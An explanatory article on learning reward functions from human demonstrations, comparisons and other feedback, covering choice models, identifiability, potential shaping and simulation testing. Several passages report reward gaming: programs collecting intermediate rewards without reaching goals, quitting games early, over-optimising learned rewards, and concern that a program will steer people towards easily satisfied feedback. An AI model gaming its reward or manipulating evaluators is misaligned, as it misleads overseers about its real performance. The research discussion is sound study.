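# Learning Reward Functions from Human Behaviour and Preferences: What Each Application Requires

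## What a reward learner needs in any setting

A reward function assigns a number to each situation, action or course of action, with higher numbers meaning better. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains programs by trial and error. The program acts, receives a reward from this function, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Traditionally, engineers write the function by hand. In reward learning, a program works it out from evidence that people supply, such as how they do a task themselves, which of two results they prefer, or when they push a machine aside.

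Two lines of research supply most of the methods. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), researchers start from demonstrations, recordings of a person doing the task, and look for a reward that would make that behaviour sensible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge what a program has done, and a reward model, usually a neural network, learns to predict their judgements. Chat assistants made RLHF famous, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work that two groups published independently in 2011.

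Engineers can write a reward by hand when they can measure what they want. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated walking figure whose reward adds bonuses for survival and forward movement and subtracts a penalty for effort. There is no obvious formula like this for a household robot or a car in a busy city. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, say that in many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem.

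One problem is that success often comes late and rarely, so engineers add smaller rewards along the way to guide the program. Kaufmann and colleagues list cases in which a program accumulated these intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, or quit a game early to avoid losing points. Hand-set weights also transfer poorly between settings. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a robot arm that must balance efficient movement against its distance from a person and from a table. Weights that produce good motion in one layout can send the arm too close to the person in another.

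Learning the reward creates its own problems. Kaufmann and colleagues report a concern that a program will learn to exploit mistakes in people's judgement, or to steer people towards feedback that is easy to satisfy. Every learned reward also depends on assumptions about how people's wants lead to their behaviour, and those assumptions can be wrong.

A task from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) illustrates the basic terms. A robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table, past a laptop and near a person. The state is everything relevant at one moment, here the positions of the arm, mug, laptop and person. An action is the arm's next small movement. A trajectory is one whole carry, from lifting the mug to setting it down. The policy is the rule that picks a movement in every state, including states nobody planned for, such as the person leaning across the table.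 The reward function gives a number to each state and action. A trajectory's return is the sum of these numbers, often with later steps counting for a little less.

Many systems compute the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of the situation. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each second of carrying and a further 3 for each second above the laptop. A straight path takes 6 seconds, 2 of them above the laptop, and scores −12. A detour that avoids the laptop takes 9 seconds and scores −9, so it is better. If the laptop penalty is lowered from 3 points to 1, the straight path scores −8 and becomes the better one. Changing that one weight changes which path is better, so the learner, meaning the program that fits the reward, has to find the weights.

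### What feedback costs the people who give it

Demonstrations hold a lot of information, but the person has to be able to do the task. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. The effort of demonstrating also depends heavily on the equipment. Merker and colleagues compared 12 people who answered comparison questions with 12 who gave corrective demonstrations by guiding a robot arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the demonstrations on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Overall workload was 17.4 for the comparisons and 24.2 for the demonstrations, but with groups this small the difference could be chance. Demonstrating may be less of a burden when the person only has to press keys. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and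 Simmons (2021) gave 144 online participants either a lunar-landing game or an image-captioning task, and found that demonstrations and thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels demanded the least mental effort.

To answer a comparison, a person only has to choose between two options and needs no skill at the task. Each answer gives little information, though, so the learner needs many of them. One protocol for personalising an assistive robot, in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), required up to 153 comparisons, one for each pair of 18 configurations, with a hard stop at 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. Waiting for each comparison can add to the burden. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons that each took about 45 seconds to generate. Several users complained about the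 wait, and users overall did not find the combination easier to use than demonstrations alone.

Researchers disagree about whether ratings are easier to give than comparisons. Participants in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave about 14.0 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues hold that comparisons are generally easier to give, and less prone to bias and inconsistency, because a person who rates one clip at a time has to remember the standard they are using. Both may be right. A comparison normally covers two clips, so participants making comparisons got through about 17 clips a minute, and fast ratings don't help if the same person's "4" means something else an hour later.

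Corrections take more effort because the person has to watch the machine, notice the fault and then supply something better. Koppol and colleagues did not test corrections, but they put them in the same family as marking the good part of a behaviour, which was the most mentally demanding of the four tasks they tried. Pressing an off switch takes far less effort, but it reveals only that something was unacceptable, not what would have been good.

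Clicks, purchases and journeys require no extra effort from people, since they are by-products of what people were already doing. Kaufmann and colleagues call such feedback implicit. It is far more plentiful than deliberate feedback but harder to learn from, because people who click on a video aren't trying to teach anything. Surveys can collect direct reports of satisfaction or regret, which clicks don't record, but every question interrupts someone, so a survey yields few answers per person and none from those who ignore it.

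### From choices to numbers

None of this evidence is a reward. To get from one to the other the learner needs a choice model, a rule that links what a person wants to what the person does. The usual one borrows a formula from physics, the Boltzmann distribution:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here c is the option the person chose, r is the reward, and the sum runs over every option c′ that the person had. The person is more likely to choose an option with a higher reward, but never certain to. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows without limit the probability that the person picks the best option approaches 1.

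Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. Many probability distributions fit that description. A modeller who wants to assume nothing more should choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread out. By a standard theorem, this is the Boltzmann distribution, with a lower β for a larger shortfall. The formula therefore assumes nothing about people's mistakes beyond their average size. The derivation is not evidence that people make mistakes in this pattern, and psychologists have documented many systematic biases that do not fit it.

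Now give the person just two options, A and B. The sum has two terms, and dividing top and bottom by exp(β · r(A)) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, and the formula turns round easily:

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) · ln(P / (1 − P))

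Let A be the coffee robot's detour and B the straight path, and suppose the owner picks the detour in 70 of 100 trials. The odds are 7 to 3, so β times the reward difference is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The detour is then better by about 0.85 points if β is 1, or about 0.42 if β is 2. The choices fit both cases equally well, because the formula depends only on the product of β and the reward difference.

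That matters when part of the reward has fixed units. With the penalty for carrying fixed at 1 point per second, the owner's choices imply a penalty of about 1.92 points for each second above the laptop if β is 1, and about 1.71 if β is 2.

The example also shows that estimating a single reward difference takes many trials. If the trials are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference at β = 1 runs from roughly 0.42 to 1.27. If the owner had picked the detour in 7 trials out of 10, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 2.2, and it would be unclear which path the owner prefers. In practice, the program fits one reward function to many different pairs at once instead of repeating one question a hundred times. It chooses the weights that give the recorded answers the highest probability. Because features recur across pairs, answers about different pairs help estimate the same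 weights.

Researchers can estimate β by having people act on a reward function that the researchers already know, which leaves β as the only unknown. In the user study for *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), participants learned how many points each colour of tile was worth, then gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons in a session of about 45 minutes. Someone who picks A over B 70 times in 100 when A's true reward is 0.42 higher has a β of about 2. Participants gave the demonstrations first, under time pressure, and the comparisons afterwards, so there is no reason to expect the same β to fit both.

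For a demonstration the options are all the trajectories the person could have produced. Write ξ for a trajectory and Z for the sum over all of them:

P(ξ) = exp(β · r(ξ)) / Z

With β folded into the reward, this is the maximum-entropy model of IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. Z is hard to compute because nobody can list every way to carry a mug. Yu and colleagues note that a program can compute it exactly in small problems with discrete steps but has to estimate it from samples in continuous ones.

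When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the slope of the log-probability with respect to each weight equals the amount of that feature in the demonstrations minus the amount the model predicts on average. Fitting stops when the two amounts match. If the owner's carrying motions pass above the laptop for half a second on average, the program adjusts the weight on time above the laptop until its predicted motions do the same.

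*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that applies the Boltzmann rule to one action at a time and scores each action by the best return the person could expect after it. This suits tasks in which chance affects what happens after an action. Unlike a comparison of two recorded clips, both versions require some knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, because they compare what the person did with what else could have happened.

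### The options the person had

The two formulas differ only in the list of options, and Jeon and colleagues built on that observation to develop a general scheme they call reward-rational choice. It treats any human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, often one that nobody wrote down, and assumes that the person chooses approximately well, following the Boltzmann rule. To use a new kind of feedback, a designer must specify the options and the machine behaviour each one stands for, because the reward applies to trajectories and cannot score a shove or a button press directly. They treat some common kinds of feedback as follows.

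| Feedback | Options the person chose from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Those trajectories |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | Those trajectories |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Off switch | Press it, or leave it alone | Staying still from then on, or carrying on as planned |
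| Praise or punishment | One or the other | What the machine did, or what the person had expected of it |

Baur and colleagues model a rating from 1 to K by assuming that the person forms a noisy impression of the trajectory's return and sorts it into one of K bins. The bins can differ in width, so the step from 2 to 3 may represent a larger difference in return than the step from 4 to 5. A program can also learn one reward from several kinds of feedback. If each piece of feedback is independent given the reward, the program multiplies their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind.

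The learner has to know which options the person had, because they make up the denominator. Suppose a chair blocks the detour, so the owner carries the mug straight over the laptop. With only one option, the numerator and denominator are equal and the probability is 1 whatever the reward, so the learner can't infer anything about how the owner feels about the laptop. A learner that wrongly counts the detour as available will conclude that the owner hardly cares about the laptop.

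An option can also be missing because the person never noticed it. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who overlooks a cheaper, larger pack of peanuts and so buys the expensive one in flashy packaging from the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

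They then measured the loss from these mismatches in simulation, on small grids with patches of lava, by giving a simulated person one set of possible demonstrations and the program another. The median loss was zero for every type of mismatch they tried, but the averages were higher. The worst losses came when the program assumed the person had an excellent option they lacked and also left out options they did have. These losses were about ten times the worst losses from the closest types of mismatch. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst option in the program's set, and the program learns roughly the opposite of the true reward.

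A mismatch can arise from an ordinary assumption. In another grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal". That ruled out a path that avoided the lava altogether, so the person demonstrated a long one that crossed it, and the program learned a badly wrong reward. This is a reason for anyone collecting data to record the available options along with the person's choice.

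### Three questions for every setting

Someone who builds or audits a reward learner can put the same questions to it whether it plans routes or adjusts a prosthesis.

- What data does it use? The answer should cover who supplied the feedback, in what form and at what cost to them, and whether the record includes the options they passed over. It should also say whether the data reach the situations in which the system will act.
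- What does it assume about people and about the environment? On the human side this means the choice model, the value of β, the set of options, and whether everyone shares one reward. On the environment's side it means how actions lead to outcomes, and whether the recorded state contains what the person was reacting to.
- How did anyone test the result? A good fit to the data that produced the reward is a weak test. The useful ones set it against something it has not already seen.

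The assumptions about people are the easiest to leave unstated. For instance, a single β implies that a person is equally careful about everything. But someone who takes great care to keep the mug off the laptop may pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own β, which is zero for a feature the person ignored.

Yu and colleagues distinguish three ways to test a learned reward. Researchers can train a policy on it and score the policy's behaviour by an independent measure, though a poor score may be due to the training algorithm. They can compute a distance between the learned reward and the true one, if the true one is known. Or they can convert the reward into a form that people can read and look for anything odd. Outside simulation the true reward is unknown, so evaluation depends mostly on how well the learned reward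 predicts choices that were not in the training data and on how the system affects people once it is running.

### Ranking, training and explaining

How good a learned reward has to be depends on its use. The least demanding use is ranking a few candidates. For example, a planner proposes four paths for the mug, the reward function scores them, and the robot takes the one with the highest score. Only the order matters, so the value of β makes no difference unless the reward includes other terms with fixed units. If the planner proposes only sensible paths, a mistake does little harm. Showing that the reward correctly predicts people's choices among similar candidates is almost enough to justify using it this way.

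Training a policy requires a much more accurate reward. The training algorithm searches a huge range of behaviour for whatever scores highest, including behaviour that no person ever judged, so it finds errors that would never affect a choice among four sensible paths. Past some point the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation. Kaufmann and colleagues point to an underlying mismatch, which is that the program learns its reward by predicting comparisons but then uses it to train a policy. The data should therefore include bad behaviour. Merker and colleagues showed their participants simulated trajectories partly for this reason, because a safety filter on a real robot would have removed the unacceptable ones, and reward models that learn only from acceptable behaviour give too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

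The third use is to explain behaviour. A transport planner may want to know how many minutes of delay drivers will accept to avoid a toll, or a hospital may want to know what its doctors trade off when they choose a dose. Both want the reward weights themselves and may never build a policy from them. Accurate prediction is not enough for this use, because quite different rewards can predict the same choices equally well.

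## How much of a reward the data can determine

Even unlimited data may not identify the true reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy. In IRL, any observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards. The simplest is zero everywhere, and as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal under it. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the others by the widest margin. That rules out the zero reward, but it only breaks ties, and there is no particular reason to think that people's real rewards have wide margins.

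The Boltzmann model also rules out the zero reward, because a person who valued everything equally would act at random. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) use this point in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to dispute the common belief that IRL can never recover a reward. They call a reward identifiable if perfect knowledge of the behaviour would determine it, usually up to an added constant. Whether a reward is identifiable depends on the environment. The main obstacle is a family of rewards that is much harder to rule out than the zero reward.

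### Potential shaping

Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. It can be anything, except that it must be zero in states where the task has ended. Then change the reward as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, s′ is the next state, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this change, called potential shaping, never alters which policy is best.

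On a trajectory through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second step is discounted once, so it adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends only on the starting state. The returns of all trajectories from that state therefore change by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

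They also proved that the only other safe change is multiplying the reward by a positive number, unless the engineer knows more about the environment.

### A reward that stops working when the room changes

Suppose the coffee robot has only three states: at the counter with a mug, at the owner's desk, and finished. At the counter it can go to the desk or put the mug on a shelf, which ends the job. At the desk it can only hand the mug over, which also ends the job. The discount factor is 0.9.

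| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Set off for the desk | 0 | 9 |
| Hand over the mug | 10 | 0 |
| Put the mug on the shelf | 4 | 4 |

Reward B is Reward A after shaping, with a potential of 10 at the desk and 0 elsewhere. A delivery is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under Reward A and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under Reward B. The shelf is worth 4 under both, so delivery is best under both. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would mistakenly use the shelf about 0.7% of the time under either reward, so no number of demonstrations in this room could show which reward is the true one.

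Now suppose someone runs a cable across the floor, and the robot trips over it and spills the coffee whenever it sets off. The only transition that has changed is setting off, which now leads straight to "finished". Under Reward A, setting off earns 0 and the shelf earns 4, so the robot should use the shelf. Under Reward B, setting off still earns 9, so the robot sets off and spills the coffee every time.

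This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem. In the shaping formula, the bonus depends on the next state, so recalculating it for the new outcome would make the two rewards agree again. Reward B goes wrong because it attaches the bonus to the action alone. Including the next state in the learned reward doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody in the old room ever set off and ended up in "finished", so the demonstrations don't constrain the reward for that step. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Wherever an action's outcomes differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any chosen value, some reward fits the old demonstrations perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment.

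The data must therefore determine a reward more precisely if the learner is to reuse it in a new environment. Any reward with the right best policy is enough in the old room, but in the new room the learner has to know how much the owner values each step for itself and how much for what it leads to.

### Which feedback removes which ambiguity

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that even perfect knowledge of a noisy policy leaves one free number per state in the reward. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent equations, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 400 equations for 500 unknowns.

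They proved that a second set of demonstrations can determine the reward up to an added constant. The demonstrators must share one reward but face sufficiently different transitions or have different discount factors. In the coffee example, suppose the owner demonstrates both with and without the cable. At β = 1, the choices without the cable show that setting off plus 0.9 times the handover is worth 5 more than the shelf. The choices with the cable show that setting off alone is worth 4 less than the shelf. Subtracting the second from the first gives 9 for 0.9 times the handover, so the handover is worth 10, which rules out Reward B. If the two environments differ enough in theory but are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the reward.

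Kim and colleagues found that data from one environment can be enough to determine the reward when the person has a known, sufficiently distant deadline. Their main result assumes that each action has only one possible outcome in a given situation and that the person can get from any situation to any other. Under these assumptions, the reward is identifiable, up to a constant, if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop through the environment.

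A maze in which every loop has an even number of steps shows why. Its squares can be coloured alternately black and white, so anyone who starts on black is on white after one step and back on black after two. Adding a bonus to all black squares then adds the same total to every trajectory of a given length from the same start, which doesn't change behaviour. Letting the mouse stand still breaks this pattern, and Kim and colleagues advise neuroscientists who want to infer what mice value to design their mazes that way. The result does not hold in every environment where chance plays a part. If all actions lead to a random state, for example, having a favourite state doesn't affect how a person behaves.

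Skalse and colleagues extended the analysis to comparisons. Their results assume a correct choice model, a known β and unlimited data from a single environment.

| Feedback | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect planner | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping, if all starting states have the same potential |
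| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing, for steps that can happen |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments everything except the order and sign of single-step rewards |

None of these kinds of feedback determines the reward for steps that cannot happen. Demonstrations also do not determine how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes.

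Short clips can distinguish Reward A from Reward B without any cable. A clip of the robot setting off scores 0 under Reward A and 9 under Reward B, while a clip of the handover scores 10 under Reward A and 0 under Reward B. This works only if the owner judges only what happens in the clip. An owner who watches the robot set off and thinks of the coffee it will bring may answer as if Reward B were true.

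Noisy comparisons determine more about the reward than error-free ones. Under the Boltzmann model, we can infer the size of a difference in reward from the error rate, whereas a perfect judge's choices show only the order. Knowing that the owner ranks delivery above the shelf and the shelf above a spill isn't enough to decide whether a 50% chance of delivery is worth the risk. Most of the other feedback that Skalse and colleagues studied is enough to find the best policy in the environment it came from.

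Feedback from some environments also reveals more about the reward than feedback from others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features but different layouts. Feedback from one grid yields a reward that works in both, but even unlimited feedback from the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have a program choose where to collect demonstrations. It cycles through the available environments to get a reliable first estimate, then picks those that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. In their experiments, this significantly cut the number of demonstrations needed to learn a reward that transfers.

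### When the choice model is wrong

These results all assume that people choose as the model describes. A wrong β does little harm because it only rescales the whole reward, but other errors can be much worse. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate set out to find exactly which errors each choice model can tolerate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded that a very wide class of models cannot guarantee an accurate reward if there is any error, however small, in the observed policy, the discount factor or the transitions.

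Potential shaping helps to explain why a tiny error in the discount factor γ can matter so much. Suppose the owner's discount factor is 0.9, the programmer assumes 0.91, and a reward function gives −910.1 for setting off, 1,010 for the handover and 4 for the shelf. At 0.91, a delivery is worth −910.1 + 0.91 × 1,010 = 9, so this reward function fits the demonstrations perfectly. At the owner's real discount factor, a delivery is worth −1.1, and the shelf is better. Potentials can be arbitrarily large, so they can magnify any error in γ, but limiting the size of the rewards limits the damage.

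The theorem concerns guarantees, and a particular learner may still do well, as learners often did in Freedman and colleagues' simulations. But fitting the observed behaviour does little to ensure that a learned reward will generalise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a toy problem in which two experts had different discount factors, unknown to the learner. For every pair of discount factors that the researchers tried, exactly one reward, up to a constant, reproduced the experts' behaviour. About 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. Cao and colleagues' method of using two discount factors therefore depends on knowing those factors.

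The trajectory version of the Boltzmann formula can itself be misspecified. Kim and colleagues point out that it does not hold in general when chance affects outcomes. It makes lucky trajectories exponentially more likely, as if the person could control chance.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Most reward-learning algorithms arbitrarily choose one of the rewards that fit the data and treat it as the true one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead choose the answer with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences that any fitting reward allows and returns the midpoint, so the error is at most half the width of that range.

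In a simulated test of Rob-ReL, a person called Alice gives a value to each of three kinds of object on a road. By her values, the first of two policies was better than the second by 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that fit the feedback put this difference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.20, with a maximum error of 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary reward that fit the feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback did not determine which policy Alice preferred.

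With enough data, Rob-ReL will, with high probability, come as close as the user likes to the lowest possible worst-case error. It needs limits on the size of the rewards, at least one reward that satisfies all the feedback with some margin, and a way to explore the environments where people gave demonstrations. The true reward must also be among those that fit the feedback, and a wrong model of how people choose can exclude it.

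Another approach is to plan with the average of the rewards that fit the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use this to find the policy that does best in a new environment on average over those rewards. The full set of rewards is unbounded, so they must first choose a bounded part of it to average over. They show that limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 favours some policies before any data arrive, so they instead limit the long-run values that each reward produces, which removes this bias in the original environment.

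The centre then has a simple formula. If the person is a perfect planner, each demonstrated action scores 1 and every other action in the visited states scores 0. In the maximum-entropy model, each action scores the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. A program can estimate these scores from recorded demonstrations alone, without a simulator. If the choice model is correct, the resulting policy is also optimal for the person in the original environment. The maximum-entropy version requires that the demonstrations reach every state and that the person takes every action with at least some minimum probability.

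When the cable appears, only the robust approach shows how large its error could be. If rewards must lie between −10 and 10, the old demonstrations allow setting off to be anywhere from 4 points worse than the shelf to 14 points better. The robust estimate is 5 points better, with a maximum error of 9. Setting off is actually 4 points worse, so the estimate has the wrong sign, but the size of the possible error is a clear reason to collect more feedback. The centre scores setting off at about 0 and the shelf at about −5, so the robot sets off and spills the coffee. In Lazzati and Metelli's own grid simulations, the centre also tended to repeat the person's actions, even when each command moved the agent in the opposite direction from before.

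### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing rewards number by number would treat Rewards A and B as very different, even in the room where they lead to the same behaviour. Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC in 2020 to avoid this. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γ · r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ · r(S, A, S′)]

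E means the average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently from distributions that the researcher chooses. Potential shaping does not change the standard form. If ρ is the correlation between the two rewards' standard forms over randomly drawn steps, the EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 when the rewards differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

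*STARC* (2023) defines a broader family of distances that also account for where actions lead. A STARC distance puts both rewards into a standard form, divides each by its overall size, and measures how far apart the results are. One standard form replaces the reward for each action with the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the average action under some fixed policy. With this form and a policy that picks actions at random, Rewards A and B are at distance 0 in the original room and at the maximum possible distance once the cable is there.

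EPIC and STARC measure the distance between two rewards, so they can measure a learned reward's error only when the true reward is known. When it isn't, researchers can still compare rewards learned from two halves of the same data. A small distance would mean the estimate is stable, but it could still be wrong because both rewards could have been learned using the same wrong choice model.

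## Testing methods in simulation, where the true reward is known

Researchers usually try out a new reward-learning method in a simulator or a video game. A simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without damage, and the program can reset the world after each attempt. These worlds also come with a ready-made reward, such as a game's score or a robot's forward speed. Researchers hide this reward from the learner, which builds its own from feedback. They then train a policy on the learned reward and score that policy with the hidden one. This test assumes that the hidden reward matches what people want, but people who watch the task sometimes want something else.

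### The 2017 loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training loop with two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. Many later methods build on this loop.

1. The policy acts in the simulator, at first more or less at random, and the program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recording.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The program discards the pair if the person declines.
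3. The program fits the reward model to all the answers so far with the Bradley–Terry formula, taking a clip's reward to be the sum over its steps.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's predictions. The new behaviour supplies new clips, and the loop repeats.

To choose which pairs to show, the program trains three reward models on different random samples of the answers. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps the ones the three models disagree on most. This is a crude shortcut, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

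People sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is clear, but the plain formula gives them almost no chance of picking a terrible clip over a good one. The reward model therefore assumes that 10% of answers are random. Half of those are right by chance, so the predicted probability that a person picks the better clip never exceeds 95%.

For most tasks, contractors made the comparisons after reading a one- or two-sentence description, spending 3 to 5 seconds on each. With 700 comparisons per task, the system nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Given 5,500 comparisons per game, it improved substantially on most of seven Atari games but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People judged less than 1% of what the policies did. The system also trained a one-legged figure to do backflips,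 for which nobody had written a reward, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

The training loop has to keep collecting answers as the policy improves. When all the answers were collected at the start, the program sometimes learned to play Pong without losing or scoring points, which led to very long rallies. The early clips showed only poor play, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy learned to get a high predicted reward without a high true one.

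### Simulated teachers

The Pong test used a simulated teacher, a program that looks up the true reward of both clips and picks the clip with more. It costs nothing and answers instantly, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times and change one thing at a time. Christiano and colleagues found that on the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On Atari, simulated answers often did about as well as human ones with 40% fewer answers.

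A basic simulated teacher makes no mistakes and always applies the same standard. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave real-time feedback on three games, and the same person often gave very different scores to stretches of play that looked nearly identical. Slow reactions may explain part of this, since a late response is matched to the wrong moment. Adding random mistakes to simulated answers doesn't reproduce people's systematic biases.

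Simulated teachers also leave out useful things people do. In the driving game Enduro, a program rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it gets little reward to learn from. The human contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting policy beat one trained on the real score with a standard algorithm.

Researchers can also use real people and tell them the reward, as they do to estimate β. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), participants learned the true reward before they compared clips, while the learning algorithm saw only their answers. The researchers could then check those answers against two models of how people judge a clip, either by the reward it contains or by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. The experiments tested whether training participants or rewording the question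 brought their answers closer to a chosen model.

Many methods are never tested on real people. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 45 studies of learning from preferences, published from 2012 to 2024. They found that 22 had tested their algorithms on people other than the authors and 23 hadn't, with one paper appearing in both groups. Of the studies that used outside participants, only 41% included non-experts, and none gave enough detail about who the participants were. Among the 18 studies that stated how many participants they had, the median was 19. The review excluded work on language models, so it doesn't describe how developers test chat assistants.

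### Comparing and combining kinds of feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used simulated teachers to compare six kinds of feedback in ten environments, from walking robots to highway driving. The teachers gave ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, as well as descriptions, which score a whole group of similar situations, and comparisons of two such groups. The learner received about 10,000 items of each kind.

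Descriptions and comparisons of groups generally produced the best policies, and descriptions also worked well when the researchers added noise. But each simulated description contained the average true reward of its group, so the learner received something close to the hidden reward itself. A person who could accurately supply 10,000 such scores would have little need for reward learning. A more useful finding is that ordinary comparisons, the usual choice, had no consistent advantage over the other kinds of feedback.

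Metz and colleagues also found that a learned reward's correlation with the true one poorly predicted how well the policy would do. On a simulated humanoid, policies came close to expert level with rewards that correlated poorly, while on a four-legged figure the correlation was high but the policies were mediocre. Potential shaping may explain part of the mismatch, because it lowers plain correlation without changing the EPIC distance.

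To combine all six kinds, they trained a separate reward model on each and averaged the predictions. This matched the best single kind for a running figure but did no better than the average single kind for a walking one.

Baur and colleagues instead fitted one reward to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops together. They assumed that people are more likely to stop the machine the further its actions fall short of the best available ones. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100, the combination scored between 93.5 and 100 in all six environments. In a lunar-landing game, it scored 93.5, while averaging separate models scored 59.9. But demonstrations alone scored 115.7 in that game, so adding other feedback doesn't always help.

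All the feedback in these tests was simulated, and using more kinds of it also meant using more feedback in total. With the total held fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind on the control tasks, but on small grids one informative kind often did better. The tests also corrupted one kind at a time without changing the learner's assumptions. On two of the grids, the combination kept at least 90% of its score when the comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, but with corrupted demonstrations it kept only 38% on one grid and 50% on the other.

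### Getting more from each human answer

A rating can carry more information than a comparison. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) take one clip from each rating level, rank the clips by predicted return, and penalise the mean squared gap between rank and rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The method doesn't require knowing how much better one level is than the next.

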